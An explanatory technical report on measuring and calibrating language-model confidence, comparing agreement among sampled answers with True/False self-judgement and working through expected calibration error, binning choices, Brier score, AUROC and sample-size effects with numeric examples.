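# Calibration of language-model confidence: agreement among sampled answers compared with True/False self-judgement

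## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model's confidence in an answer is a number from 0 to 1, read as the probability that the answer is correct. The confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so eight in ten of all answers given a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Language models have no single built-in measure of confidence, so researchers construct one from the model's behaviour. They can ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or they can show it one answer and ask whether that answer is true or false. The two methods can give different numbers for the same answer, and researchers can only find out which is more reliable by measuring.

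### How a model draws an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in its fixed vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next.

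The sampling temperature, written T, sets how much chance enters each draw. The software divides every logit by T before it applies the softmax, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/T). Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, work through a toy customer-support system with four possible next tokens:

| T | look up order (logit 2.5) | escalate case (1.35) | ask for details (1.0) | deny request (−1.0) |
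|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The logits are the same in every row. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it towards less likely tokens. As the temperature T approaches zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. (T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so most software treats it as a special case.) Anyone who measures confidence by counting matching answers has to take temperature into account, since lowering it generally makes the answers match more often without adding any information to the model.

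### Checking a probability against the world

Meteorologists were scoring probability forecasts decades before there were language models to test, and almost the same procedure works for both. One rainy day can't show whether a 30 percent chance of rain was accurate, so meteorologists need many forecasts to check. They take every day with a 30 percent forecast and count how many were wet.

In *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim tested the calibration of about seven million rain forecasts, which three American providers issued for 753 weather stations over the twelve months from November 2008. The National Weather Service's day-ahead forecasts of 10, 20 and 90 percent passed the test, but rain came more often than its forecasts between 40 and 80 percent implied. A calibration curve plots the observed frequency against the forecast probability, with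 perfect calibration along the diagonal.

For a language model, each answer corresponds to a day, and a correct answer corresponds to a rainy day. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Researchers usually summarize the curve with one number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer. It also depends on which questions are in the set, so a model can be calibrated on trivia but poorly calibrated on mathematics. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) includes this dependence in its formal definition of calibration.

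### Calibration is not discrimination

Rain fell in about 23 percent of the twelve-hour windows that Bickel and colleagues used to score the National Weather Service. A forecaster who always gave a 23 percent chance of rain would have been very nearly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions, assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and gets 70 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 30 answers are wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses this example to distinguish calibration from accuracy.

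Now imagine a second model that also gets 70 out of 100. It gives a confidence of 1.0 to each of its correct answers and 0.9 to each of its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.97 against an accuracy of 0.70, and of the answers it rates at 0.9 not a single one is right. As a guide to its own mistakes, though, it is flawless: a user who discards everything below 0.95 keeps all the correct answers and none of the errors. (All of its overconfidence has to sit on the wrong answers. If every answer at some level of confidence is correct, that confidence cannot be too high.)

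Unlike the first model, the second has discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. If you draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, AUROC is the share of such bets you would win. The second model scores 1, the maximum, while the first scores 0.5, the same as chance, because every pair is a tie.

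The Brier score is meant to capture both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better. The always-70-percent model scores 0.21 and the overconfident ranker 0.243, so the model whose confidence is useless for finding errors scores slightly better.

The score's components explain why. *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain for one another, gives Allan Murphy's decomposition, in which the score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting events into groups with different outcomes, plus a term that depends only on how common the event is. That last term is 0.21 for both invented models. The first model has no penalty and no credit. The second has a credit of 0.21 but a larger miscalibration penalty of 0.243.

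The second model's fault is easier to repair. Replacing every 0.9 with a 0 would reduce its Brier score to zero, whereas no relabelling can separate right answers from wrong ones when a model always gives the same number. *Forecast verification* likewise notes that a biased rain forecast may still separate wet days from dry ones, and that recalibration may then improve it.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, evaluate their confidence scores by AUROC and deliberately leave out calibration error. They argue that the percentages models write down are often on the wrong scale, and that agreement over a handful of samples moves in coarse steps. With two samples, for example, the leading answer can only score 0.5 or 1. These are fair reasons, but an experiment designed this way can show only which method ranks answers better,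 not which is better calibrated.

### One trivia question, three confidence scores

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten separate times, at a temperature above zero, and it answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The sampling agreement for Canberra is then 7/10, or 0.7. Many researchers call this score self-consistency. Computing it requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, because a model may write "Canberra" on one run and a full sentence on the next. Nakkiran and colleagues have a second language model reduce each reply to a short standard form before they count.

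The other method gives the model the question and a proposed answer, "Canberra", in a new prompt and has it judge whether that answer is True or False. The probability that the model assigns to "True" is called P(True). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) read it directly from the model's token probabilities in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the Anthropic study that much of the later work builds on. A user who cannot see those probabilities can ask for the verdict ten times and count the replies. If nine of them are "True", the sampled verdict score is 0.9.

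So the same answer has a confidence of 0.7 by one method and 0.9 by the other, and both figures are calculated correctly. They differ because agreement measures what the model tends to answer when given only the question, while the True/False judgement measures how the model rates an answer it has been given, whether or not it would have produced that answer itself.

The agreement scores for different answers to a question must add up to one, but the True/False scores need not. If more of ten samples say Canberra, fewer can say Sydney, yet a model may well judge both cities correct when asked about each separately. This difference matters most when a question has several right answers. If the question asks for a moon of Jupiter, the samples may be split among Io, Europa and Ganymede. Each answer then has low agreement even though all three are correct, while the model could still give each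 one a high True/False score.

A third method, stated confidence, is to have the model write down how confident it is, as in "I am 80 percent sure". Much of the literature calls this verbalized confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats stated confidence, P(True) and agreement as the three representative ways of getting a confidence from a model. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes stated confidence as the cheapest measure in deployed systems, since it takes a single request and no access to the model's internals.

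A model's stated confidence can be nearly the same for every answer. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat-style models with three to nine billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models and more careful prompts can do better, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that for some post-trained models the stated number is better calibrated than the raw token probabilities. This report uses stated confidence mainly as a point of comparison for agreement among sampled answers and True/False self-judgement.

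### Base models and post-trained models

The same architecture can give quite different confidence scores at different stages of training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further to act as an assistant. They first train it on examples of good replies (instruction tuning) and then often apply reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of replies that human raters or automatic checkers score well. Nearly every chatbot the public uses is post-trained.

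Post-training tends to damage calibration. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and found the post-trained version more overconfident in all three model families. They measured confidence as the average probability of an answer's tokens, not by agreement among sampled answers or True/False self-judgement. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.17 when the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored its own answers, and 0.03 when the base model scored the same answers. For Qwen2.5 the error fell from 0.34 to 0.11, and for Olmo 2 from 0.21 to 0.03. Olmo 2's developers publish the model from each stage of post-training, and calibration was worse than the base model's at every stage.

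Why this happens is less clear. Kadavath and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever behaviour earned the most reward, which would look much like sampling at a lower temperature. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add an argument from Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training a model to do well on them encourages guessing. Both explanations are plausible, and they could easily both be true. A result about base models may not carry over to the chatbots built from them, so anyone comparing agreement among sampled answers with True/False verdicts has to specify which kind of model they used.

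### What people want the score for

Confidence is most commonly used for abstention, which means withholding a low-confidence answer or passing it to a human checker. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that engineers already use agreement among sampled answers this way, and to decide which questions to send to a more expensive model, although a model's answers can agree because it makes the same mistake every time. In agents, which take actions as well as producing text, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe confidence as the signal for whether to act, ask the user or stop.

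How well calibrated a model's confidence needs to be depends on how it is used. An office whose staff can check fifty answers a day only needs to find the fifty least likely to be correct, and a good ranking does that even if every score is too high. A clinic that wants no more than one automatic answer in a hundred to be wrong needs a cut-off, which it can take directly from the scores only if answers scored 0.99 are correct 99 percent of the time.

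Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration.

Kadavath and colleagues also studied calibration because it bears on honesty. An AI system can report its uncertainty faithfully only if it can distinguish what lies within its knowledge from what doesn't, and they treat calibration as a first test of that ability. If the probabilities a model assigns to its own answers match how often those answers are correct, the model must carry some usable information about the limits of its knowledge. Researchers can then compare that information with the model's statements to users.

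## How is expected calibration error calculated, and what can it hide?

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers take a list of answers, each with a confidence score and marked right or wrong. They group the answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidence only ever takes three values:

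| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.015 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.16. As a formula, with N answers in total:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, accₖ is the fraction of them that are correct, and confₖ is their mean confidence. The formula uses absolute values so that underconfidence in one bin can't cancel overconfidence in another. Averages over all 100 answers do allow this cancelling. The model's mean confidence is 0.82 and its accuracy is 0.69, a difference of only 0.13, because its underconfidence at 0.3 offsets some of its overconfidence at higher confidence levels.

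On a calibration curve, the three bins become three points. The point at confidence 0.3 is slightly above the diagonal, with an accuracy of 0.4. The point at 0.7 is just below the diagonal, and the point at 1 is well below it, with an accuracy of 0.8. A line through the points rises less steeply than the diagonal, as it does whenever confidence is too extreme at both ends.

A common variant squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

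RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accₖ − confₖ)² )

For the example, the root-mean-square version gives 0.167. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer this version because squaring gives large gaps more weight, and badly calibrated predictions tend to do the most harm. Kadavath and colleagues report both versions and consider the root-mean-square one better founded in theory, though less common. The square of 0.167 is 0.028, which is the miscalibration penalty in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score for these 100 answers.

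Both formulas need every answer marked right or wrong, but free-text answers can't always be marked that way. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, scored GPT-3.5-turbo's trivia answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, then varied how much overlap counted as correct. One confidence measure looked worse than the others when the threshold was below 0.2 and best when it was above 0.8. They plotted AUROC, but ECE also depends on which answers are marked correct. They propose rank-calibration, which needs no threshold and checks only whether average answer quality falls as uncertainty rises.

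### Where one bin ends and the next begins

Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale evenly, for instance into tenths. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers, so they are narrower where scores are concentrated. Roelofs and colleagues describe fifteen equal-width bins as the most popular choice in the literature, but in their tests on image classifiers, equal-count bins gave estimates closer to the true calibration error. Image classifiers often give confidence scores near 100%, so most answers fall in the top equal-width bin and the lower bins have too few to give a reliable accuracy.

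Kadavath and colleagues use ten equal-count bins, so each bin has the same weight and their ECE is the plain average of the ten gaps. For multiple-choice questions, their charts include the probability of every option, right or wrong, while their ECE includes only the option the model gave the highest probability. They note that this makes the ECE larger than it would be with all the options.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 four-option questions. It always gives its top option a probability of 0.9, splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other three, and is right 80 times. The ECE is 0.10 if only the top options are counted. It falls to 0.05 if all 400 probabilities are counted, with one bin for each value, because three quarters of them are small probabilities for options that are nearly always wrong.

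With equal-count bins, the ECE can depend on how tied scores are ordered. If the 100 answers from the first table are sorted into ten bins of ten, the top six bins contain only answers at 1.0 and together contribute 0.12 in any order. The fifteen answers at 0.3 fill the first bin and half of the second, which they share with answers at 0.7. The scores don't determine which answers at 0.3 go in which bin, or how the answers at 0.7 are divided. Depending on how the sorting routine breaks these ties, the ECE can be anything from 0.13 to 0.29. Equal-width bins keep tied answers together, and here they give 0.16 every time.

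This matters for comparing the two confidence scores because, with ten samples, agreement can take only ten values, from 0.1 to 1, whereas P(True) read from token probabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For a score with few possible values, such as rain forecasts given in multiples of 10 percent, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) recommend in *Smooth ECE* that each value get its own bin. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also treats ECE as straightforward for discrete scores and hard to estimate for continuous ones. The argument for equal-count bins therefore applies to continuous scores and shouldn't carry over to agreement.

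### A score can be calibrated and useless

If a model gives every answer the same confidence q, all the answers fall into one bin. The mean confidence in that bin is q, the accuracy is the model's overall accuracy a, and the bin's share of the answers is 1. So:

ECE = |a − q|

The model in the example gets 69 of 100 right. If it had reported 0.69 every time, its ECE would have been zero instead of 0.16, and its Brier score would have been slightly better, at 0.214 instead of 0.220. Yet the three-level score carries some information about which answers are right, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.5 for the constant. Relabelling the three levels as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 would bring the ECE to zero and the Brier score down to 0.192, which is lower than any constant can achieve.

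ECE can also depend heavily on the difficulty of the questions. A model that assigns 0.95 confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.26 on questions where it is 69 percent accurate and 0.05 where it is 90 percent accurate, even though its confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in the second case. A difference in ECE between two datasets or two models may therefore be mostly a difference in accuracy.

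*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty and ten answers to each. One confidence score was given the difficulty of each question but ignored the answers, so all ten answers to a question received the same confidence. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83. The score looks very good by both measures, but it couldn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

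Calibration is still useful. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, illustrates this with the decision to carry an umbrella. If the penalty is 0.1 for carrying one needlessly and 0.9 for being caught in the rain without one, the sensible rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10 percent. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can do no better than apply that rule directly to the forecast. If the forecast is miscalibrated, a different cut-off might work better, but they would have to find it.

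That guarantee holds on average over everyone the forecast covers. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease-risk predictor that is calibrated for the whole population but wrong for patients with a particular medical history. If those patients are rare, they barely affect the ECE. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Overconfidence on history questions could offset underconfidence on geography questions, because ECE takes the absolute value only after averaging over the bin.

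### Too few questions make the error look larger

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost always has an ECE above zero on a finite test. If such a model gives ten answers at confidence 0.7, the chance that exactly seven are correct is only about 27 percent. Otherwise, there is a gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE counts every gap as positive, so accuracy that is too high by chance in one bin can't offset accuracy that is too low in another. The expected gap is 0.11 for ten answers in a bin, about 0.04 for a hundred, and about 0.01 for a thousand.

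*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* measures this effect under realistic conditions. Roelofs and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, generated artificial test sets from the curves, and compared each set's ECE with the true error, which was known from the curves. The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. In a separate simulation, they measured how often they could detect a miscalibrated model at a 5% false-alarm rate. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points required more than 10,000 answers.

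Language-model studies often use fewer questions than that. Xia and colleagues, for example, test on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, so a true error of two points for a single model and dataset could easily go unnoticed. Two methods scored on the same questions share some of the same sampling error, so the difference between them varies less than either figure alone. But the bias may still differ between methods. If one method's scores fall into ten bins and another's into three, the first has fewer answers per bin and tends to show a larger ECE even if the two are equally well calibrated.

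Using fewer bins reduces this noise but makes errors in opposite directions more likely to cancel. Putting all 100 answers from the first table in a single bin lowers the ECE from 0.16 to 0.13. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the number of answers. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive upper limits on the bias for both kinds of bin and use them to find the number of bins that minimizes it.

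One older method of correcting for the bias estimates how much of each bin's gap is due to chance and subtracts it. Roelofs and colleagues add a second method, which keeps increasing the number of equal-count bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They then used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. The standard estimate led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three of the classifiers, and the new estimate did so for seven.

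### Small changes in confidence can cause large jumps

Gopalan and Hu describe a case in which a very small change in confidence raises the ECE from zero to almost 0.5. A model answers two kinds of question in equal numbers. It always gets the first kind wrong and the second kind right, but reports 0.5 confidence for both, so its ECE is zero. If it instead reports 0.49 for the first kind and 0.51 for the second, the two groups are scored separately. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.49 in each group, so the ECE is 0.49.

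Binning makes the ECE depend on where the bin edges fall. With ten equal-width bins, an edge at 0.5 separates the two groups, and the ECE is 0.49. With eleven, both groups fall into the middle bin and the ECE is zero. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly where such jumps can occur.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) instead measures how far the confidences would have to move, on average, for the score to be perfectly calibrated. For the scores of 0.49 and 0.51, that distance is 0.01. The smooth ECE of Błasiok and Nakkiran is a practical measure that stays within fixed limits set by that distance. It replaces bins with a weighted average of the difference between outcome and confidence around every point on the scale, with nearby answers counting most. The width of the range to average over is usually awkward to choose, but they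 set it equal to the resulting error, a condition that only one width satisfies. For the same scores, smooth ECE is about 0.06. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different measure, also called smooth ECE, with a fixed width of 0.01.

Even with smoothing, a constant confidence score still gets an ECE close to zero. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly criticizes smooth ECE plots for omitting sharpness, roughly how informative the confidences are, which makes it hard to choose between recalibration methods that trade calibration against sharpness.

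### When most answers have the same confidence

Language models produce more tied confidence scores than the classifiers for which most of these measures were designed. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to label 872 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used eight different confidence values and stated exactly 95 percent for more than half of the sentences.

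Anyone who wants to withhold doubtful answers then has few cut-offs to choose from. Withholding 23.6 percent of the answers left the rest 97.9 percent accurate. Raising accuracy above 98 percent required the next available cut-off, which withheld 39.7 percent.

The ties also distort the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, a popular summary of this trade-off that researchers use to compare methods. The curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as more of the low-confidence ones are withheld. Tied answers must be withheld together, so the curve should move in steps. Much published code instead joins the reachable points with straight lines, as if there were cut-offs between them. By convention the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when every answer has been withheld, so a large group of answers tied at the highest confidence produces a long upward slope that inflates the area.

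For the 100 answers in the first table, the area is 0.84 with straight lines and 0.77 with steps. Giving every answer the constant score of 0.69 raises the area to 0.845 with straight lines but lowers it to 0.69 with steps.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same effect in real results, averaged over four classification datasets. They measured agreement, which they call consistency sampling, across four answers sampled at a temperature of 1. For Qwen3-32B, agreement ranked first of five methods with straight lines, at 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683. The probability of the label token, which has almost no ties, scored 0.723 either way. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement also fell from first to last, among four methods.

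This reversal is about how well a score ranks answers, and the interpolation rule doesn't affect ECE. But agreement also had the highest, and so worst, ECE with Qwen3-32B, at 0.296, while the other four methods ranged from 0.202 to 0.283. The study didn't include P(True), and four samples give a very coarse agreement score, so it provides little evidence about how agreement over many samples would compare with self-judgement.

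The study's proposed remedy also shows that ECE is largely insensitive to tied confidence values. When the model writes "95", the software can average all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. On SST-2, this increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630 and reduced the share of answers that had to be withheld to exceed 98 percent accuracy from 39.7 to 28.1 percent. Average ECE across the four datasets fell only from 0.235 to 0.234.

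### What happens when the wording changes

Researchers normally measure ECE with one prompt and one answer per question, so it can't show whether the confidence would change if either were reworded. Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods on eleven models for three properties. A method is robust if its confidence stays the same when the instructions are reworded and the answer keeps its meaning, stable if its confidence stays the same across differently worded answers that mean the same thing, and sensitive if its confidence changes when the answer means something else.

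Robustness and stability were typically above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, but sensitivity was low throughout. P(True) was among the better methods, with sensitivities of 0.18 on science questions and 0.25 on PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities of varying popularity. But its ECE was 0.15 on the science questions and 0.33 on PopQA. P(IK), a score that Kadavath and colleagues introduced, had a much lower ECE, 0.06 and 0.08, but a sensitivity of 0.00 on both. P(IK) comes from a classifier that is given only the question and predicts whether the model will answer it correctly, so its score doesn't depend on the answer. It is a real-world counterpart of the difficulty-only score in the simulation.

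A score computed from the model's internal attention patterns had the lowest ECE on the science questions, 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than chance.

High sensitivity doesn't prove that a confidence score is good, either. Xia and colleagues compute sensitivity without checking which answers are correct, so a score that moves in the wrong direction counts as much as one that moves in the right direction. They left agreement out of the experiment because their measures already depend on drawing several answers to each question, but they don't expect it to be inherently better. It would give exactly the same confidence to two answers with different meanings that appear equally often among the samples.

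## How does agreement among sampled answers become a confidence score?

Anyone who can query a model repeatedly can work out its sampling agreement, because the method needs only the text of the answers. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question K times, at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
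4. Choose an answer to score, usually the one with the largest group.
5. Divide the size of its group by K.

*Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper about training one model to imitate another, uses a typical method. It samples eight responses to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Software extracts the final expression from each response and groups mathematically equivalent expressions. The largest group supplies the prediction, and ties go to the group with the earliest response. The confidence score is the fraction of the eight responses in that group, so it is always a multiple of 1/8.

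Some responses contain no usable answer, perhaps because the model reached its length limit. The recipe puts these in one group marked invalid and still counts them towards the eight. Suppose four responses give 12, one gives 15 and three break off before reaching an answer. The score for 12 is 4/8, or 0.5. Excluding the three invalid responses would raise it to 4/5, or 0.8.

### Which answer gets the score

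The answer that is scored should be the one the user will see. If a system returns the most common of its sampled answers, that answer should be scored. Nakkiran and colleagues score and grade only the most common answer, so their calibration curves describe the result of a vote, which is often more accurate than a single response.

Many systems return just one response, however, and its confidence may be quite different. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) calls this response the anchor and scores it by the fraction of further responses, called probes, that match it. In the earlier example, ten samples gave Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. If the first sample is the anchor and its answer is Canberra, six of the other nine match it and its score is 0.67. If its answer is Sydney, only one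 matches and its score is 0.11.

Zollo and colleagues leave the anchor out of the count because an answer always matches itself. If another sample would match the anchor with probability p, counting the anchor among the K samples raises the average score to p + (1 − p)/K. For p = 0.3, the average is 0.37 with ten samples and 0.53 with three. Leaving the anchor out gives an average of 0.3, however many other samples it is compared with.

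### When two answers count as the same

String matching, the rule that requires the least computation, counts two answers as the same if their text is identical, usually ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. It puts "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" in separate groups, an example from Nakkiran and colleagues. Splitting one answer into two groups lowers its score. A rule that is too loose raises the score by merging different answers.

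Entailment is a looser test. A small language model judges whether one statement follows from another, and two answers match only if each follows from the other. One direction isn't enough, because "in Australia" follows from "in Canberra" but not the reverse. Zollo and colleagues use entailment for trivia and science questions and exact matching for mathematics. When they replaced entailment with string matching, their results didn't change significantly. But they needed answers that software could extract automatically, and string matching would probably do much worse on full sentences.

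A third option is to have a language model judge which answers are equivalent. Nakkiran and colleagues do this for non-mathematical questions with Qwen3-14B-Instruct, which first shortens any full-sentence replies. Their definition of calibration includes the grouping rule, so a model can be calibrated under one rule and miscalibrated under another. Two studies that group answers differently therefore measure slightly different things, even if both call it self-consistency.

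In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) score agreement without grouping the answers. They take five answers to a question, measure how similar each pair is in meaning, and average the results. Even with a perfect similarity measure, this gives a lower score than the share of the most common answer. The ten answers in the Canberra example make 45 pairs, of which 22 match, so the pairwise score is 0.49, compared with a share of 0.7.

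In their results, average confidence was lower than accuracy, as this arithmetic would predict. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TriviaQA, average confidence was 0.38 and accuracy was 0.51. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, confidence was 0.62 and accuracy was 0.83. The ECE was 0.13 and 0.15, and at least some of that error probably comes from averaging over pairs rather than from the model.

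No matching rule helps when a question has several correct answers, such as "Name a moon of Jupiter." *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compared questions with one, two, four and six valid answers. As the number of valid answers rose, the models became more accurate but their confidence fell.

### Share, lead and entropy

The share of the top answer ignores how the remaining answers are divided. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compare it with two scores that use more of the distribution. One is the lead, which they call the first-second distance: the share of the most common answer minus the share of the runner-up. The other is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

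entropy score = 1 − H / log(m), where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answer i and m is the number of distinct answers. The entropy score is 0 when all the distinct answers are equally common and approaches 1 as one answer takes over. (If all the samples agree, the formula divides zero by zero, and the sensible convention is to give a score of 1.)

| How the answers split | Share | Lead | Entropy score |
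|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2 and 1 out of 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 8 and 2 out of 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 8, 1 and 1 out of 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 50% and 49%, with eight others sharing 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 50%, with nine others sharing 50% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Lyu and colleagues use the example in the last two rows to show that the share doesn't distinguish between the two situations. The lead and the entropy score both do, but they rank the two in opposite order of confidence. The 50–49 split is almost a coin toss when measured by the lead, but fairly certain when measured by the entropy score, since nearly all the answers fall on two of the ten options. The lead looks like the better guide here for deciding whether to trust the top answer.

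Of the three scores, only the share estimates a probability, the chance that the model would give the same answer again. The lead and the entropy score also run from 0 to 1, but there is no particular reason for either to equal the accuracy. If answers with a 7–2–1 split are right 70 percent of the time, the share is calibrated and the other two are underconfident, though they could still rank answers well.

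In practice the three scores differ modestly. Lyu and colleagues compared their Brier scores, where lower is better, for eleven models on nine datasets of mathematics, multi-step questions, planning and family relationships, with 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4. For Codex, an older OpenAI model, the share scored 0.151, the lead 0.159 and the entropy score 0.175. The share was also best for six of the eight open models. The two exceptions were both post-trained. The lead was best by 0.001 for the instruction-tuned Mistral, and the entropy score was best for the Olmo model trained with reinforcement learning. The entropy score was also best for GPT-3.5-turbo, at 0.205 against 0.221 for the share. For GPT-4, all three were within 0.005 of each other.

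Lyu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning explains why the alternatives do better on some models, and they recommend the lead or the entropy score for models trained with it. Part of the reason may be that the lead can never exceed the share, so using it lowers an overconfident model's scores. They tested the effect of reinforcement learning directly on only one pair of Olmo models, and they warn against applying their advice too widely.

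The study also compares agreement with P(True), but only on Codex. The share had a Brier score of 0.151, against 0.188 for P(True), or 0.179 when the P(True) prompt included eight worked examples. These results favour agreement, but the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so it doesn't show which method is better calibrated. The share's Brier score also fell from 0.232 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Lyu and colleagues read this as better calibration, but a change in accuracy alone can change the score.

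### How many samples are enough

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, describe the share as a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an estimate from random draws, of how the model's answers are really distributed. If the model gives some answer with probability p, the share of that answer in K independent samples has a standard error of

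√( p(1 − p) / K )

If a model gives an answer with probability p = 0.7, the standard error of that answer's share of the samples is 0.26 with three samples, 0.14 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. Ten samples can't reliably distinguish an answer the model gives 60 percent of the time from one it gives 80 percent of the time.

This noise makes even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose that an anchor's true agreement is p, that anchors with true agreement p are correct exactly a fraction p of the time, and that p is spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Draw K independent probes and count the k that match. Every value of k from 0 to K is then equally likely, and Bayes' rule gives the expected accuracy of the anchors with k matches:

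(k + 1) / (K + 2)

The reported score is k/K, which is further from the middle. With three probes:

| Matches | Reported confidence | Expected accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The four rows are equally common, so the ECE is the average gap, 0.133. With five probes it is 0.086, with ten 0.045, with twenty 0.024 and with a hundred 0.005. For an even K it is exactly 1/(2(K + 1)). These figures assume a separate bin for each possible score and an unlimited number of questions, so they exclude the bias from a small test set. This error shrinks only with more samples per question, not with more questions.

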